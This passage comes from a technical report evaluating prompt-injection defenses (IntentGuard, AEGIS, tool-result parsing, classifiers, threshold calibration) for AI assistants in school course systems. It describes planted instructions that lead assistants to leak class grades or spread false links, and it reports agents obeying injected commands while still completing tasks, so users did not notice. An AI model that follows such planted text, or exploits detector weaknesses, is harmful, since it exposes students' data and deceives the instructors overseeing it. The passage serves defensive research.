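3. If the match lies in a tool result, the software either asks the user for confirmation or masks the passage and runs the model again.

In the discussion example, the model's list might contain the summary, the reminders and the message to Student A. The summary and the reminders would match the instructor's request, but the message would match a student's post, and the software would act on that match. Homework instructions that the model only reads would not appear in the list, which avoids the false alarm about the professor's email.

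The outcome is worse when a student asks for help planning an essay. Here the model does intend to follow the 800-word limit, which comes from a tool result. IntentGuard would either prompt the student to approve the limit or mask it, and a plan made without the limit isn't much help.

Kang and colleagues tested IntentGuard on AgentDojo with two open models, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20B. In the strongest attack, another language model kept rewriting the planted text to get around the defense. IntentGuard cut this attack's success rate from 72.3% to 9.2% with Qwen3-32B and from 73.1% to 10.4% with gpt-oss-20B. It raised no false alarms on harmless tasks, and the models completed as many of these as before. On Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, the same kind of attack succeeded against Qwen3-32B every time without IntentGuard and 8.5% of the time with it. Qwen3-32B completed slightly fewer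 harmless tasks there with IntentGuard, 81% compared with 84%.

These results depend on the model listing every instruction it follows. Kang and colleagues checked this for Qwen3-32B under the strongest attack, using both the users' instructions and the planted ones. The model followed 10.9% of all the instructions without having listed them. It followed about 30% in total, so more than a third of the instructions it followed were missing from its lists. Some of the missing instructions may have been the users' own, which would do no harm.

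IntentGuard adds little delay, because the model produces the list and the answer in one run. The bigger obstacle is that it requires inserting text into the model's reasoning. Developers can do this with an open model running on their own computers, but companies that sell access to closed models generally don't allow it.

### Reading the model's internal states

As a model reads a text, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Like the model's written intentions, these numbers are a sign of how it has interpreted the text. Chen and colleagues' own detector, AEGIS, uses them directly.

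One argument is that instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to carry out requests, places instructions close together in a distinctive part of the model's hidden states, while ordinary information remains widely spread. A detector can then measure how far the hidden state of a new text lies in the direction of the instructions.

To find that direction, AEGIS uses about 200 examples. For each layer, it calculates the average hidden state of the instructions, μ₁, and of ordinary text, μ₂. The direction *w* is then

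*w* ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)

where Σ describes how the hidden states of instructions vary among themselves. The difference between the averages points from ordinary text toward instructions. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to features that vary between instructions with the same purpose, such as "summarize" and "TL;DR". The score of a new text is the product *w* · *h*, where *h* is its hidden state.

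AEGIS sets the threshold for each layer from the scores of harmless texts, so that only a chosen share of them exceeds it. It then combines several layers by counting their votes or adding up their scores. If seven layers each wrongly flagged 10% of harmless texts, and their mistakes were independent, at least four would flag the same harmless text only about 0.3% of the time. But the layers of one model process the same text, so they're likely to share some mistakes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their theoretical error limit optimistic.

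In their test, AEGIS missed at most about 0.2% of the planted instructions in each of eight kinds of attack, and it added about 120 milliseconds. The false positive rate is less certain, because the paper's text gives 0.29% while its results table gives 2.9%. The table is almost certainly right, since the accuracy of about 98.5% fits only the higher number. At 2.9%, a detector that scored 24 harmless posts separately would flag at least one about half the time, again assuming independent mistakes. AEGIS still flagged far fewer harmless texts than Attention Tracker, another detector that uses internal signals, which flagged 39% of them.

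The test used seven language tasks, none of which resembles reading a course, and no agents with tools. This is a serious gap because Chen and colleagues designed AEGIS to detect the "imperative intent" of a text, and an assignment sheet is mostly instructions. A school could reset the thresholds using its own harmless pages, but if assignments score as high as planted instructions, thresholds that let the assignments through will also miss the attacks. Hidden states don't show whether an instruction falls within what the instructor asked the assistant to do.

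AEGIS also needs access to the hidden states, which companies don't provide for closed commercial models. A school could perhaps run a small open model purely as a scanner, but the small model may process a forum post differently from the assistant's model.

### Extracting only the data the task needs

Yu and colleagues' method, tool-result parsing, passes on only the part of a tool result that the assistant needs. They observe that tools often return much more than that, and that planted instructions tend to sit in the excess. With this method, they try to avoid having to judge whether a text contains an attack.

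The main step is ParseData. When the assistant decides to call a tool, a language model specifies the data it expects, the format the data should have and the limits its values should fall within. After the tool runs, a language model extracts the smallest set of data that meets this specification.

Suppose a student asks when an essay is due. ParseData would expect a single date, probably within the current term. The assignment page might contain three paragraphs of description and a planted instruction, but the assistant would receive only the date. A sentence can't pass as a date, so ParseData would remove the planted instruction even if no detector would have recognized it.

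This doesn't work for an instructor who wants a summary of a discussion, because the assistant needs the posts themselves. For long passages of text, Yu and colleagues add a second step, CheckTool, which gives the tool result to a language model and checks whether the model responds by requesting another tool call. If the model doesn't, CheckTool treats the text as safe. Otherwise, it either rejects the result or tells the model which tool the text triggered and has it remove the passage responsible.

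Student A's request for the scores would probably trigger a tool call, so CheckTool would remove the request. A request for a flattering mention in the summary wouldn't trigger a call, so it would pass. CheckTool can also remove legitimate instructions. If an assignment page tells students to post a draft in the forum, the model might call its posting tool, and CheckTool would then delete that part of the assignment.

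Yu and colleagues tested both steps on AgentDojo with three open models. The table gives the share of tasks each model completed without an attack, followed by the success rate of the strongest of three standard attacks.

| Defense | gpt-oss-120b | Llama-3.1-70b | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% / 26.5% | 49% / 22.2% | 84% / 29.8% |
| Protect AI's classifier | 39% / 4.1% | 34% / 5.3% | 37% / 6.3% |
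| ParseData, then CheckTool | 48% / 0.5% | 29% / 0.0% | 45% / 0.1% |
| CheckTool, then ParseData | 44% / 0.3% | 28% / 0.2% | 37% / 0.0% |

The attacks almost never succeeded. But once both steps were in place, Qwen3-32B, the most capable of the three models without a defense, failed at more than half of the harmless tasks, which would soon lead an instructor to switch it off.

CheckTool seems to cause much of the loss in Qwen3-32B. Yu and colleagues found that a model with stronger reasoning made better use of ParseData but more often mistook normal data for a trigger in CheckTool. With ParseData alone and the whole conversation as context, Qwen3-32B completed 72% of the harmless tasks, and about 0.9% of attacks succeeded, averaged over the three types. The published average of 0.69% includes the condition without attacks as a zero. This is a much better trade-off than using ParseData and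 CheckTool together. But the extra context made Llama-3.1-70b worse, so a school would have to test the method with the model it uses.

With both steps in place, Qwen3-32B completed more tasks under attack than without one, which is hard to explain. Yu and colleagues suggest that the additional processing causes mistakes on harmless data but helps when there is an attack to remove. But removing an attack should at best restore the normal result, so this can't be the whole explanation. The figures for harmless data cover only 97 tasks and may be a little unreliable.

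Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't stop an attacker from supplying false data in the right format. In their example, a user wants to pay a doctor, and a tool result gives the attacker's email address as the doctor's. The address has the correct form, and the assistant calls only the tool that the user wanted. In a course, a student could post a false link to the week's quiz, and the assistant could copy it into the reminders. They also tested the method mainly in English, so it is unclear how well it works in a Spanish or Chinese course.

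## Choosing a confidence threshold

Most detectors described so far produce a confidence score, and whoever runs the inspection layer has to choose the score at which the layer acts. Lowering this threshold raises recall, the share of injected tool results that the detector flags. It also raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless results that it flags.

Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms can make a classifier miss far more injections. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran PIGuard, the classifier that came first in Mozilla AI's comparison, on tool results from the AgentDojo benchmark. At its default threshold of 0.5, PIGuard flagged 73% of the injected results and 20% of the harmless ones. At a threshold high enough to limit false alarms to 1%, it flagged only 2% of the injected results.

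### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose the AI assistants at a school receive 10,000 tool results, and 10 of them contain a planted instruction. The detector has a recall of 98.6% and a false positive rate of 1%, as OpenAI reported in 2025 for its default judge. It flags about 10 injected results and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Only about 10 of the 110 alarms are real, which is a precision of 9%.

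If π is the base rate (the share of all results that are injected), *R* the recall and *F* the false positive rate, then

precision = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*)

Half of the records in OpenAI's 2025 test set were positive. At that base rate, the same detector has a precision of 99%.

| Base rate | Injected results in 10,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,930 | 50 | 99% |
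| 10% | 1,000 | 986 | 90 | 92% |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 1 | 100 | 1% |

The base rate of 0.1% is an assumption. Nobody seems to have measured how often tool results in schools contain planted instructions, and the rate probably varies widely between courses, partly because some instructors hide text themselves. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which discusses the same arithmetic in another field, recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates.

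When injections are rare, reducing false alarms raises precision far more than improving recall does. Perfect recall would raise the school's precision only from 9.0% to 9.1%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%.

A precision of 9% may be more tolerable than it sounds. An instructor who makes ten requests a week, with six tool calls each, receives 900 results in a fifteen-week term. That means about nine false alarms and one real one, which is manageable if each takes a few seconds to check. The danger is loss of trust, which *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) lists among the harms of false positives.

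Published tests rarely use realistic base rates. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. They also calculated how their own detectors would perform when attacks were rare. One detector scored a random hijacked session higher than a random harmless one about 88% of the time. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, it would raise 12 false alarms for every real one. If 0.1% were hijacked, 0.4% of its alarms would be correct.

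These detectors score the record of a finished session, so the exact figures don't apply to single tool results. But Abbasi and colleagues also found that precision depends heavily on the kind of harmless material in the test, which probably holds for single tool results too. At a 2% attack rate, the same detector's precision was 11.7% when the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when they were all difficult cases. A school with a large computer security program has many difficult cases.

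### False alarms in published tests

Many detectors have false positive rates far above 1% on tool results. To get results that were certainly harmless, Liu ran the tool calls in AgentDojo's correct solution to each task, without a language model or an attacker. The newer version of Protect AI's classifier flagged 30.1% of these results. Because most tasks need several tool calls, 69.1% of tasks had at least one false alarm. This helps explain why an agent in Yu and colleagues' tests completed fewer than half as many harmless tasks with a version of this classifier as it did without the classifier.

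PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the results and gave the highest possible score to a message that only confirmed a password change. At that flag rate, the instructor in the earlier example would get more than 260 false alarms a term.

Protect AI's classifier flagged 0.5% of educational web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 66.9% of results from τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. But three of the fifteen detectors that Liu tested, Meta's two Prompt Guard 2 models and a classifier from Horizon-Labs, each flagged less than 1% of the harmless results on both benchmarks.

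Part of the problem is the format of tool results, which often arrive as records full of field names and punctuation. Removing the field names cut PIGuard's false positive rate from 20% to 6.7% with almost no change in recall. Another classifier, Sheltron, accepts a label for the source of the text. Labeling τ-bench results as tool results instead of "other" cut its false positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4%. An inspection layer can easily make both changes, but neither made a poor detector perform well at a strict threshold.

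A threshold chosen for one kind of text can also fail on another. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set thresholds for three classifiers so that 1% of harmless typed prompts would exceed them, then applied the same thresholds to harmless emails and tables. Protect AI's classifier flagged 40% of these documents, and the two Prompt Guard 2 models flagged 14.5% and 2.7%. The thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, so a setting such as 0.7 doesn't mean the same thing for every detector.

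Some school subjects are especially likely to cause false alarms. For *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, Unit 42 sent 1,000 harmless prompts to three AI platforms with their filters at the strictest settings. One platform blocked 131 prompts, including 95 math questions and 25 requests to review code. The other two blocked seven between them, all code reviews. The tests date from before March 2025 and covered general content filters for typed prompts, and Unit 42 belongs to a company that sells security products. The exact rates therefore matter less than the finding that math and code can trigger false alarms.

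Shire and Kim (2026) found a similar problem with security topics in *PIDS-Bench*. They trained a classifier that separated attacks from harmless text almost perfectly on material like its training data, but it flagged about 31% of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. Raising the threshold a little wouldn't have helped much, because 32% of the harmless texts in a larger set that included these prompts scored 0.9 or higher.

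### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that a result is injected, *C*fp the cost of a false alarm and *C*fn the cost of a miss. Flagging the result has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*fp, because the flag is a mistake only if the result is harmless. Letting it through has an expected cost of *pC*fn. Flagging is cheaper when

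*pC*fn > (1 − *p*)*C*fp

which rearranges to

*p* > *C*fp / (*C*fp + *C*fn)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold should be 0.5. OpenAI's suggested threshold of 0.7 implies a ratio of *C*fp to *C*fn of 0.7 to 0.3, so a false alarm counts as about 2.3 times as bad as a miss. For an assistant that can message students, a miss seems worse than a false alarm. A false alarm may take a minute of the instructor's time, but after a miss the assistant could send the class's grades to one of the students. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the threshold should be 1/101, or just under 1%.

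The right threshold also depends on what the layer does with a flagged passage. Labeling the passage as data does almost no harm, so it makes sense at a much lower probability of injection than withholding the passage does. The harm from a miss depends on how often the assistant's model follows planted instructions. If it ignores nine out of ten, the average miss does a tenth as much harm as a successful attack.

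The rule holds only if the score is a calibrated probability, meaning that about 70% of the results that score 0.7 are injected. Scores from pattern rules aren't meant to be probabilities. ai-tool-guard's *Injection Detection* describes a tool that checks the arguments of tool calls, not tool results, and uses the highest weight among the patterns it finds as the score. A web address has a weight of 0.4, and the strict example in the documentation blocks calls at 0.4. An assistant with that setting couldn't post an announcement containing a link.

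### Correcting a score for the base rate

A detector's scores are calibrated for a particular base rate of injection. Suppose half the tool results in a test set were injected, and 95% of the results that the detector scored at 0.95 were injected. The odds of injection at that score are 19 to 1. Since the test set started from even odds, a score of 0.95 is evidence that multiplies the odds by 19.

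At the school, where 1 result in 1,000 is injected, the starting odds are 1 to 999. Multiplying by 19 gives 19 to 999, a probability of about 0.02. About 98% of the school's results with a score of 0.95 would therefore be harmless.

For a score *s*, a test base rate π₀ and a local base rate π, the correction is

corrected odds = *s*/(1 − *s*) × [π/(1 − π)] ÷ [π₀/(1 − π₀)]

and the corrected probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

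If the scores are calibrated for a test set that is half injected, a score of 0.7 means a 0.23% probability of injection at the school. Flagging a result at that score makes sense only if a miss is about 430 times as harmful as a false alarm. The same threshold can therefore be very lenient or very strict, depending on which base rate the scores reflect. If a miss is 100 times as harmful, the threshold on the uncorrected score would be about 0.91.

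The correction assumes that the school's harmless and injected results both resemble those in the test. The evidence on false alarms shows that the harmless results often don't, so a school can't simply apply the formula to a vendor's figures.

### Calibration of classifiers and LLM judges

A common way to measure calibration is to sort results into bins by score, then compare the average score in each bin with the share of its results that contain injections. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of results in each bin. An ECE of 0.05 means an average gap of five percentage points.

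Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, asked GPT-5.5 to state the probability that a text was an attack. On 47,611 examples, its stated probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.22. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 17% of the attacks, and it gave the missed attacks an average probability of 0.06.

The alternatives were worse. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model had an ECE of 0.82, and Jev, a commercial model whose developer trained it to give calibrated probabilities, had one of 0.54. Attacks made up 88% of the examples, so these figures don't predict the error at a school. They're still good evidence against treating a language model's stated confidence as a true probability.

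Temperature scaling is a standard remedy for miscalibration. It converts each score to the logarithm of its odds, divides by a constant chosen on labeled examples, and converts the result back to a probability. Scaling reduced Prompt Guard 2's ECE to 0.57, but the model still missed 93% of attacks at a threshold of 0.5, because dividing by a constant can't change the order of the scores or move one across 0.5. GPT-5.5's ECE rose slightly after scaling, to 0.27, although another measure of its probabilities improved. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) also found that models that screen content are miscalibrated, and that the most effective remedy differed between prompts and responses.

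A low expected calibration error (ECE) isn't enough to show that a detector is useful. Biswas measured an ECE of 0.062 for the larger Prompt Guard 2 model on a set of documents, some of which contained planted scams or misinformation. On the documents with these attacks, the model's scores averaged 0.907 below the correct value of 1.

Only 60 of the 838 documents contained attacks, so a detector that scored every document zero would have had an ECE of 0.072. At the school, a detector that scored every tool result 0.001 would be perfectly calibrated and would catch no attacks. The larger error that Biswas reports therefore mostly reflects missed attacks, and calibration figures are useful only alongside recall.

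Biswas also found that the three classifiers typically scored the attacks they missed as at least 99% likely to be safe. Sending uncertain cases to a person would catch few of those attacks.

### Long texts and repeated attempts

False alarms add up when a layer scores a document in pieces, as they do with the 24 discussion posts. For 20 pieces at a false positive rate of 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, if errors are independent. To keep the rate for the whole document at 1%, each piece would need a rate of about 0.05%.

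Errors on pieces of the same document probably aren't independent, because whatever sets off the detector in one piece of a programming assignment is likely to occur in the others. It is simpler to set the threshold using the highest score from each complete result, which accounts for any dependence between the pieces without anyone having to estimate it. A long submission has more chances than a short post to produce a high score, so the two may need different thresholds.

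Repetition also helps an attacker. With a recall of 98.6%, the detector's chance of catching all of 50 independent attempts is 0.986⁵⁰, or about 49%, so the chance of at least one miss is about even. Real attempts wouldn't be independent. Posting the same sentence 50 times may produce the same score each time, while a student who can see how the assistant responds can change the wording and succeed more often than with independent attempts.

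But those 50 attempts would produce about 49 alarms, normally under one student's name. A layer that counts alarms by author could send everything from that student to a person for review after the first few alarms. It should count only alarms that a person has confirmed. Otherwise, a student in a security course could lose access to ordinary help because the detector keeps repeating the same false alarm.

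### Two thresholds

A single threshold forces the layer to treat a doubtful result as either safe or hostile. With two, it can pass results below the lower threshold, withhold those above the upper one and send the rest to a person for review. Developers can similarly set ai-tool-guard to deny a suspicious tool call, require approval for it or only log it.

If a review costs *C*r and the reviewer is always right, passing a result without review has a lower expected cost than reviewing it when *p* is below *C*r/*C*fn, and withholding it without review does when *p* is above 1 − *C*r/*C*fp. Lan and colleagues use illustrative costs of 1 for a false alarm, 100 for a miss and 0.5 for a review. With those costs, the layer would pass results when *p* is below 0.005 and withhold them when it is above 0.5.

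The base rate depends on who wrote the text, and the loss from a miss depends on which tools the assistant can use next. The table gives example thresholds for the uncorrected score of a detector calibrated on a test set in which half the examples contained injections. It assumes base rates of 0.1% for text written by students and 0.01% for pages that only the instructor can edit. The loss from a miss is 10 if the assistant can only read and 1,000 if it can message students without approval. The losses from a false alarm and a review remain 1 and 0.5.

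| Author of the text | What the assistant can do next | Review from | Withhold from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Read only | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| Student | Message students without approval | 0.33 | 0.999 |
| Instructor | Read only | 0.998 | 0.9999 |
| Instructor | Message students without approval | 0.83 | 0.9999 |

When a reviewer is available, the assistant's tools affect only the score at which review begins. The choice between reviewing and withholding depends on how burdensome a review is and how much harm a false alarm does. If nobody is available, as may happen when the assistant runs overnight, the single-threshold rule applies again. The inspection layer should then withhold a student's post that scores above about 0.5 if the assistant can send messages.

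"Next" has to include every tool the client will offer for the rest of the conversation, because the text stays in the model's input. The layer could also respond to a middling score by requiring approval for later messages and edits. The instructor would still get a summary of the discussion and would have to check only the calls that could do damage.

Many detectors give most texts scores close to 0 or 1, so the difference between 0.999 and 0.9999 may not mean much. A school could instead rank results against its own harmless material. For example, it could review results that score higher than 99% of that material and withhold those that score higher than 99.9%.

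Review helps only if the attacks that a detector would otherwise miss fall between the two thresholds. Lan and colleagues tested this by sending the least certain cases from Jev and the two Prompt Guard 2 models to GPT-5.5. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, the combined system had to send more than 91.8% of all inputs to the reviewer, and it still flagged 41% to 46% of harmless inputs.

The reviewer was part of the problem. To avoid misses, Lan and colleagues had set its threshold so low that it flagged nearly every harmless text in the calibration data. A careful instructor would flag fewer harmless texts, but no instructor will read nine out of ten tool results.

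### A test set from real courses

To choose thresholds, a school needs examples of what its own tools return. Liu's replay method adapts well to an LMS.

1. Make private copies of several finished courses and run the read tools on them, saving exactly what the detector would receive. Include programming assignments, math, lab instructions, role-play exercises and a security course in which students quote attacks. Someone should check the material, because a real course may already contain an instructor's hidden prompt.
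2. Add harmless test instructions in places where other people can write, such as the end of a post, a file name or a comment in code. Some should sound like normal course procedures instead of well-known attacks. Run the same tools again and mark a result as injected if it differs from the clean version. Liu found that searching for the added text is unreliable, because a tool may reformat it.
3. Use some courses to choose the threshold and others to measure its performance. Splitting by course keeps near-identical posts from one discussion out of both groups.
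4. Set the threshold at the score that only the chosen share of harmless results exceeds, as Chen and colleagues do for AEGIS.
5. On the remaining courses, measure recall and the false positive rate separately for each kind of material. Then check calibration, giving the harmless results enough weight to match the expected base rate.

Confirming a low false positive rate takes a fairly large test set. *PVDetector* (2026) used 100 harmless queries to set a threshold for a false positive rate of at most 1%. But even if a detector flags none of 100 harmless texts, its true false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. It takes about 300 harmless texts without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to be equally confident that it is below 0.1%.

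Invented examples are no substitute for real ones. Shire and Kim retrained their classifier with extra harmless examples that resembled attacks. Its false positive rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on similar, specially prepared texts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on harmless prompts from public collections. A school that wrote its own tricky examples could easily conclude that it had solved the problem of false positives, even though its security students would still encounter them every week.

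Averages can hide missed attacks too. Another of Shire and Kim's classifiers caught only 43.5% of attacks in code, but nearly all attacks in other subjects. If one course in twenty teaches programming, the school's overall recall could be high even if the classifier missed most attacks in the programming courses.

The school should measure again whenever the detector changes, even if the new version has the same name and design. When Shire and Kim trained one classifier five times, changing only the random starting point, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. The school should also measure again when the tools change. In Abbasi and colleagues' tests, hiding all the tool names from one detector raised its false positive rate from 19% to 66% at the same threshold.

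Between full tests, the school can track the share of results that the detector flags. A jump from 1% to 5% could mean an attack, a new kind of assignment or a change in the tools' output, so someone should read a sample of the new alarms before changing the threshold. Raising the threshold until the number of alarms returns to normal could make the detector miss more attacks. When Abbasi and colleagues tried something similar with unlabeled data from unfamiliar tools, one detector's recall fell to between 12% and 27%.

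## How well inspection works in tests

To measure how a defense affects both attacks and ordinary work, researchers give a complete assistant a series of tasks and compare what it does with and without the defense. A detector's recall doesn't show how often attacks on the assistant succeed, because the model may ignore a planted instruction that the detector missed. It also doesn't show whether removing an instruction that the detector caught took away something the task needed.

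### The design of a test

Each test case combines a user's task, an assistant with tools, and an instruction planted in something the assistant will read. In a test based on the discussion example, the task would be the summary and the reminders, and the attack would succeed if Student A received the class's scores. The testers also run the task without the planted instruction to see what the assistant normally does.

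They can then report three measures:

- The attack success rate is the share of attempts after which the assistant does what the attacker wanted.
- Task completion is the share of the user's tasks that the assistant finishes, with or without an attack.
- The false alarm rate is the share of harmless results or tool calls that the defense stops.

A low attack success rate means little without the other two measures. A layer that withheld every tool result would reduce attack success to zero and make the assistant useless. An incompetent assistant also has a low attack success rate, because it fails at the attacker's task as well as the user's.

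Deciding whether an attack succeeded can be hard. A program can check for a concrete result, such as a changed file, but it will miss an assistant that began to follow the injected instruction and got stuck. An LLM judge can read the whole record of a run, but it also makes mistakes. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used both methods, which disagreed on about 11% of runs.

People also labeled a sample of runs. They thought the assistant had complied with the planted instruction in 60 of these, and the study's usual judge, GPT-4o-mini, missed 24 of the 60. The sample deliberately included many disputed runs, so the judge probably does better overall. Still, small differences between published success rates may reflect the judge as much as the defense.

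### INFUSE: reminders, delimiters and guard models

INFUSE tests agents that use a computer's command line. It has 40 tasks, such as debugging a program or organizing files, and 56 planted instructions with aims such as stealing credentials or tampering with a project. Nguyen and colleagues placed the instructions in file names, file contents, settings, program output and archives. They tested 19 models in 26,220 attack runs before adding any defense.

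On average, 19.6% of the attacks succeeded according to the LLM judge and 15.4% according to the programmed checks. Newer and larger models were not reliably safer. GPT-5 followed the planted instruction in 26.3% of runs, compared with 12.6% for GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5 Nano. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but only because a spending limit cut its runs short.

GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as steps that the user's task required. It carried them out and still completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a user who checked only whether the work was done would rarely have noticed the attack. No model openly refused a planted instruction in more than 1% of runs.

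Nguyen and colleagues then tried several defenses with five of the models. They used 20 attacks on the tasks where agents were most vulnerable, so the success rate without a defense is much higher here than in the full benchmark.

| Defense | What it does | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.2% |
| Instruction reminders | Tells the model to follow only the user's marked task, and repeats this after every result | 14.3% |
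| Delimiters | Marks where each result begins and ends, names its source and says that it is data | 25.7% |
| Paraphrasing | Has a model rewrite each result in neutral language before the agent reads it | 41.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | Scans each result and replaces it with a notice if it looks malicious | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard | The same | 44.0% |

The two guard models are the only defenses in the table that work like the detectors in an inspection layer, and they did worst. But their developers designed them to screen conversations for harmful content, and a request for the class's scores isn't harmful in that sense. Their poor results are good evidence against using a general safety classifier to scan tool results, but we can infer little from them about classifiers such as PIGuard, which are trained on examples of planted instructions.

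The gap between reminders and guard models may also be less exact than it looks, because for four of the five models, Nguyen and colleagues tested the reminders, delimiters and paraphrasing on seven tasks but the guard models on up to ten.

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *pikit*, found a similar weakness in detectors that rely on simple rules. Their three detectors flagged only attacks, but missed many. The researchers tested only one coding agent, with a model they don't name.

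#### The cost in completed tasks

Instruction reminders lowered task completion by 16.9 percentage points for Gemma 3 12B but raised it by 8.6 points for GPT-4o-mini and 42.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The models were under attack in these runs, so the gains probably mean the planted instructions had been distracting them from their tasks. Delimiters lowered task completion by 18.3 points for Gemma and 3.6 points for GPT-4o-mini. Paraphrasing made attacks slightly more successful against two of the models.

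The study's 720 harmless runs apparently all took place without a defense, so it doesn't show how often these measures disrupt ordinary work. The reminders could cause problems in a course because they tell the model to ignore any instruction it later finds in a file or tool result, including the word limit on an assignment page.

An adaptation of Progent, a system that permits only the actions a task needs, caused the largest losses in task completion. It cut completion by 64% to 75% for three of the four models with completion figures, without measurably reducing attack success. Nguyen and colleagues had to adapt Progent to an agent that does everything through one command line, and they don't claim the result holds for other versions. An LMS assistant has separate tools for reading posts and sending messages, which should make permissions easier to define.

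Training the model itself to resist planted instructions worked better. Meta-SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama trained this way, reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 11.5% in its small version and from 29.6% to 7.8% in its large one.

The software around a model also affects whether attacks succeed. Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 previously successful attacks in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI, and only 22% succeeded again. Some of this drop may be chance, because they chose attacks that had worked once, and some of those might have failed even in an identical second run. But the size of the drop suggests that success rates from a bare command line don't carry over to an assistant with structured tools.

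### LivePI: screening text and checking actions

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested OpenClaw, an AI agent that works with its user's files and accounts, on a real server with test accounts for email and chat and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. This setup is closer to an instructor's assistant than INFUSE is, because the agent could actually send an email to the wrong person.

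The benchmark has 169 cases. An attack counts as successful only if the planted text influenced the agent and the agent achieved the attacker's goal. The table gives the attack success rate for each model without the added defense.

| Where the instruction was | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
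| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local document | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code repository | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Web tutorial | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

The totals depend heavily on the mix of cases. If the five locations were weighted equally, the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 would be about 30% instead of 10.7%. The repository row has only four cases, enough to show that such attacks can work but too few to estimate how often they do.

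Group chat failed completely because OpenClaw gave messages from anyone in the group the same role as the user's own requests, while tool results had a separate role. A stranger whom the user had never approved could therefore instruct the agent by posting in the group. An LMS assistant that received course chat messages this way would probably have the same flaw, and its developers could fix it without a detector.

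Zhao and colleagues then added two layers of defense. One uses pattern rules to screen text before the model reads it. The other examines each tool call before it runs and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person for review. They wrote seven rules for this set-up, covering, for example, access to wallet credentials.

The defense reduced attack success from 27.2% to 0% with GPT-5.3-Codex, the only model it was tested with. In 123 harmless tasks, the agent made 899 tool calls. The defense sent eight of them to review and blocked one, so it interrupted 1% of calls and at most nine tasks.

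These are excellent results, but Zhao and colleagues designed the rules for the kinds of attack in their own benchmark, and they say the result doesn't establish general protection. The 0% figure counts an attack as stopped if it was waiting for a person's approval, which a hurried user might give. It also combines both layers, so it doesn't show how many attacks the text screening would have stopped alone.

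The 1% interruption rate might be much higher in a course. Zhao and colleagues point out that their custom rules didn't cover many of the tools in the harmless tasks. An instructor's assistant routinely sends messages. In the discussion example without the attack, a rule that sent every outgoing message to review would interrupt one of the four tool calls.

### Defenses for educational tutors

*Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (Maiorano, May 2026) compared software defenses meant to stop students from persuading an AI programming tutor to hand over complete solutions. The test used 480 synthetic questions in English and Brazilian Portuguese, of which 369 were attacks and 111 were ordinary requests for help.

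Maiorano's own system combines pattern rules with checks on the text's structure and on repeated attempts. The study compared it with Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and with NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that used GPT-4.1 as an LLM judge in this test.

| Defense | Attacks missed | Harmless questions blocked | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules alone | 69.7% | 0% | 0.03 ms |
| Maiorano's system | 46.3% | 0% | 2.5 ms |
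| Prompt Guard 2, threshold 0.03 | 38.5% | 3.6% | 74 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, threshold 0.05 | 40.7% | 0% | About 74 ms |
| NeMo Guardrails, balanced | 0% | 16.2% | 1.5 seconds |
| NeMo Guardrails, permissive | 2.4% | 0% | About 1.7 seconds |

Maiorano presents this as a trade-off between security, usability and speed, and considers NeMo unsuitable because it blocks so many real questions. But NeMo's permissive setting blocked none of them and still caught nearly every attack, so its main drawbacks were delay and the cost of calling GPT-4.1. Maiorano writes that Prompt Guard cannot match the new system without false alarms, but it did better at a threshold of 0.05. Prompt Guard was about 30 times slower, but few students would notice a delay of 74 milliseconds.

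Both favorable settings might do worse on new questions, because they were identified by comparing results on the test set. A false positive rate of 0% on 111 harmless questions is also compatible with a true rate of up to 2.7%. Maiorano's system missed 73% of the Portuguese attacks, compared with 25% of the English ones, largely because its pattern rules covered Portuguese poorly.

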